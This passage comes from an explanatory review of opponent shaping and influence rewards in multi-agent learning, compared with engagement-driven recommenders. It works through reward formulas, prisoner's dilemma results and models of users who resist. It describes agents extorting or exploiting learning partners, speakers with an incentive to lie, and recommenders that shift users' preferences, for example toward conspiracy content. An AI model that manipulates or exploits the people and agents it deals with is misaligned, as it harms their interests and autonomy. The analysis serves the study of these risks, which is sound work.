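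Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave the shaper a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation was its best outcome. Both agents cooperated, and the opponent's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86. When the shaper's reward was instead the sum of both players' rewards, the incentives favored an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and the opponent defected. Whether shaping helps the other agent depends largely on what the designers reward the shaper for, and rewarding it for the total isn't enough to make the result fair.

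These experiments used one small model that could choose between only two actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues expect that agents able to negotiate or signal their intentions might shape one another quite differently.

Some shaping rules build in reciprocity, so the influence an agent seeks depends on how the interaction has gone. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which adds a weighted term to the value of an action. For each other agent, the term multiplies the action's benefit to that agent by a running total of how well things have gone for the shaper. Suppose an action leaves the shaper 0.5 worse off and the other agent 1 better off, and the weight is 0.5. If the shaper's total is +2, the action is worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, so the shaper takes it. If the total is −2, the action is worth −1.5, so the shaper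 declines. The method works with more than two agents.

### Which lessons from recommenders apply

The table compares the three kinds of system. Its entries on horizons and paths for the influence reward and opponent shaping are inferences from the formulas.

| | Engagement recommender | Influence reward | Opponent shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | Clicks and viewing | A change in the partner's next action | The game's own rewards, after the other agent has learned |
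| Which partner pays best | One with a strong, settled taste | One that responds to the influencer | One whose learning the shaper can steer |
| What ignoring later effects leaves | Matching people's present tastes | Influencing each action | Naive learning |
| What cutting the path through lasting change leaves | Clicks from present tastes | Signals that change the next action | Naive learning |

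**Influence without a reward for it.** A myopic recommender can shift its users' tastes by accident, and agents without an influence bonus can shift one another too. For example, two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma treat each other as fixed, but each one's defections teach the other to defect. Agents may therefore still influence one another, and do so badly, after a bonus for influence is removed. In section 3's terms, each agent's learning causes a distributional shift in the other's data, and neither takes it into account.

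**Short horizons.** Myopic training hides a recommender's incentive to change its users because the gain comes later. But the influence reward arrives at the same step as the influential action, so an agent with a discount factor of zero still has an incentive to influence its partner. It loses only the incentive to make the partner more responsive in later steps.

A short horizon might even make the influence less honest. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and expected truthful messages because, they reasoned, liars lose influence over time. A myopic speaker wouldn't be penalized for that later loss, much as a myopic recommender isn't penalized for disillusioning users with clickbait.

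Opponent shaping has two horizons, one over the rounds of a game and one over the other agent's learning. Setting the second to zero gives a naive learner, which has no incentive to shape the other agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing this incentive lowered both players' rewards from about −1 to about −2 per round, because it had made them cooperate. A designer who shortened the learning horizon to avoid extortion would also lose the reciprocity.

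**Cutting the causal path.** The path-specific objective in section 8 rewards a recommender for clicks, except the extra clicks that come from changing a user's interests. With the influence reward, cutting every path to the partner's action would make the reward always zero, because the partner's action probabilities would be the same whatever the influencer did.

Designers could still keep the reward from counting influence that works through the partner's lasting preferences, memory or learning. Part of the formula already does something similar by holding the partner's internal memory fixed at its present state when it compares the influencer's actions at a given step. But the influencer's earlier actions helped to produce that memory, so over many steps the influencer can gain by making the partner more suggestible. To remove this gain, designers could calculate each reward as though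 the partner's memory and policy had developed under a default influencer. The influencer would still earn a reward for signalling "apple over here", but making the partner trust every signal would not increase that reward.

LOLA differs from naive learning only in accounting for how an agent's policy affects the other agent's learning. A path-specific objective that excludes this effect reduces LOLA to naive learning, so it can't separate welcome shaping from extortion.

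**Baselines for a penalty.** A penalty on influence needs an estimate of what the partner would otherwise have done. The influence reward uses the average over the influencer's alternatives, which is a poor baseline for judging harm. Suppose an agent always stands in a doorway that its partner needs to pass through. Because the agent never does anything else, the average reflects only that action, and the agent's measured influence is zero. A penalty based on the same formula would therefore also be zero, even though the agent blocks its partner completely.

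Designers could compare how the partner does with how it would do if the agent were absent, but this baseline has its own problems in a game with shared resources. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues found runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's total was very high because one fewer agent was depleting the apples. (They excluded these runs from their results.) Compared with an absent agent, almost anyone who picks apples in Harvest harms the rest, including an agent that harvests with restraint.

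A reasonable reference also doesn't settle whether influence was good. The naive agent that scored −1.54 against LOLA did better than it would have against another naive learner, but worse than the −1 it would have received from steady mutual cooperation. Whether the LOLA agent helped or exploited it depends on which of these counts as what would normally have happened.

Artificial partners usually keep the same reward function while their policies change, so we can use it to judge whether influence left them worse off. The shaped opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, earned 0.10 where it had earned 1.00. When the partner is a person, like Bob, we have to decide whether to judge by their earlier or later preferences.

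### Partners and users who push back

Users in the standard recommender model respond but don't plan, whereas some learning agents can shape in return.

LOLA doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the other agent is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to steer the other without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a game in which two LOLA agents can only end up at outcomes that are worse for both, whatever learning step size they assume. Each pushes ahead because it expects the other to give way.

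An agent that plans for a LOLA opponent doesn't necessarily win either. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order version of LOLA, which assumes that the other agent uses LOLA. When it played against a LOLA agent, both agents scored lower (−1.17 and −1.14) than two LOLA agents do (−1.04). This suggests that agents may gain little by predicting each other at ever higher orders, at least in this game. However, they tested only learning rules that improve a strategy in small steps, and they expect that an opponent using a broader search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

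A person using a recommender can't calculate how the system learns, but can still try to steer it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models someone who puts on music while working. They want calm songs, but they also love a singer whose songs distract them and keep them listening longer. The app earns more from longer listening, so it has an incentive to recommend the singer. The user's deliberate side decides whether to play what the app offers, and their impulsive side decides how long they listen.

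Refusing a song has a cost now and a benefit later. Suppose the singer's music is worth 8 to the user and calm music 10, and that refusing one song by the singer makes the app switch to calm music. The user gives up 8 once to turn every later 8 into a 10. This is worthwhile only if the user looks more than five steps ahead, which corresponds to a discount factor above 0.8. In general, the required horizon is

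r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of the music the user wants and r(a) the value of the tempting music. If the two were worth 10 and 9.5, the user would have to look more than 20 steps ahead. Users who don't look far enough keep playing the singer, and Shirali describes them as aligned to the algorithm's objective. This threshold applies when other users' habits make the app favour the tempting item. If enough listeners share the user's goal, steering it is easier.

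A small button that signals dislike can shorten the horizon the user needs, because giving up the music is no longer their only way to communicate. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's utility by 0.5, and the singer's songs keep the user listening twice as long as calm ones. The user can then play the singer about half the time while pressing the button, which gives 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 at the first step instead of 0. The horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.25.

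In Shirali's model, a user's long horizon protects them, whereas in sections 2 and 3 the recommender's long horizon created the danger. But Shirali's users know what is good for them and keep the same interests throughout the session. The model therefore shows how people can steer a system towards their present goals, but not whether they would notice the system changing those goals. Once converted, Bob could use the same button to ask for more conspiracy content.

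Users can also respond by consuming less, as in section 7. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* proves that, under its assumptions, a user who clicks less each time their opinion has drifted too far will eventually stop clicking. Their friends, who click on everything, still influence them.

We can illustrate the size of the remaining drift with invented weights. Suppose that each time a user clicks, their new opinion is 40% their original opinion, 40% their friends' opinions and 20% the recommendation. When they don't click, their original opinion and their friends' opinions count equally. If everybody starts with the same view and clicks on everything, they all settle a third of the way towards the recommended view. Someone who leaves the platform, and so stops clicking, while their friends keep clicking still settles a sixth of the way towards it, half as far as if they had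 stayed.

The model also assumes that people's opinions return towards where they started when the influence stops. In a game, nothing pulls a shaped opponent back to its starting point, since it continues learning from wherever the shaper left it. Users who withdraw also lose whatever they enjoyed about the platform, so in the model withdrawal is worthwhile only for those who value keeping their opinion more than that enjoyment.

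Groups of users have more power over a recommender system than individuals do. Fedorova and colleagues study campaigns in which users deliberately interact with content they think a platform suppresses. A system that learns from limited data may learn the majority's tastes and miss those of a small group with very different interests. If enough members of the majority interact with one of the small group's favourite items, the system can detect the group and recommend better items to its members. The campaign has to be strong enough to affect what the system learns, but not so strong that the system mistakes the campaign's supporters for members of the minority.

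In a simulated campaign using records from the book site Goodreads, with a language model as the recommender, 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added books by a few niche authors to their histories. This could significantly improve recommendations for the niche readers, with very little loss of overall accuracy.

The campaigns may also benefit the platform. In their model, a recommender that values total engagement gains when protesters interact more than they otherwise would, even though they are trying to correct its behaviour. An agent with an influence reward similarly gains from a partner who resists by doing the opposite of what it signals, because it earns the same bonus as from an obedient one. The partner can reduce that bonus only by making its actions depend less on the signals.
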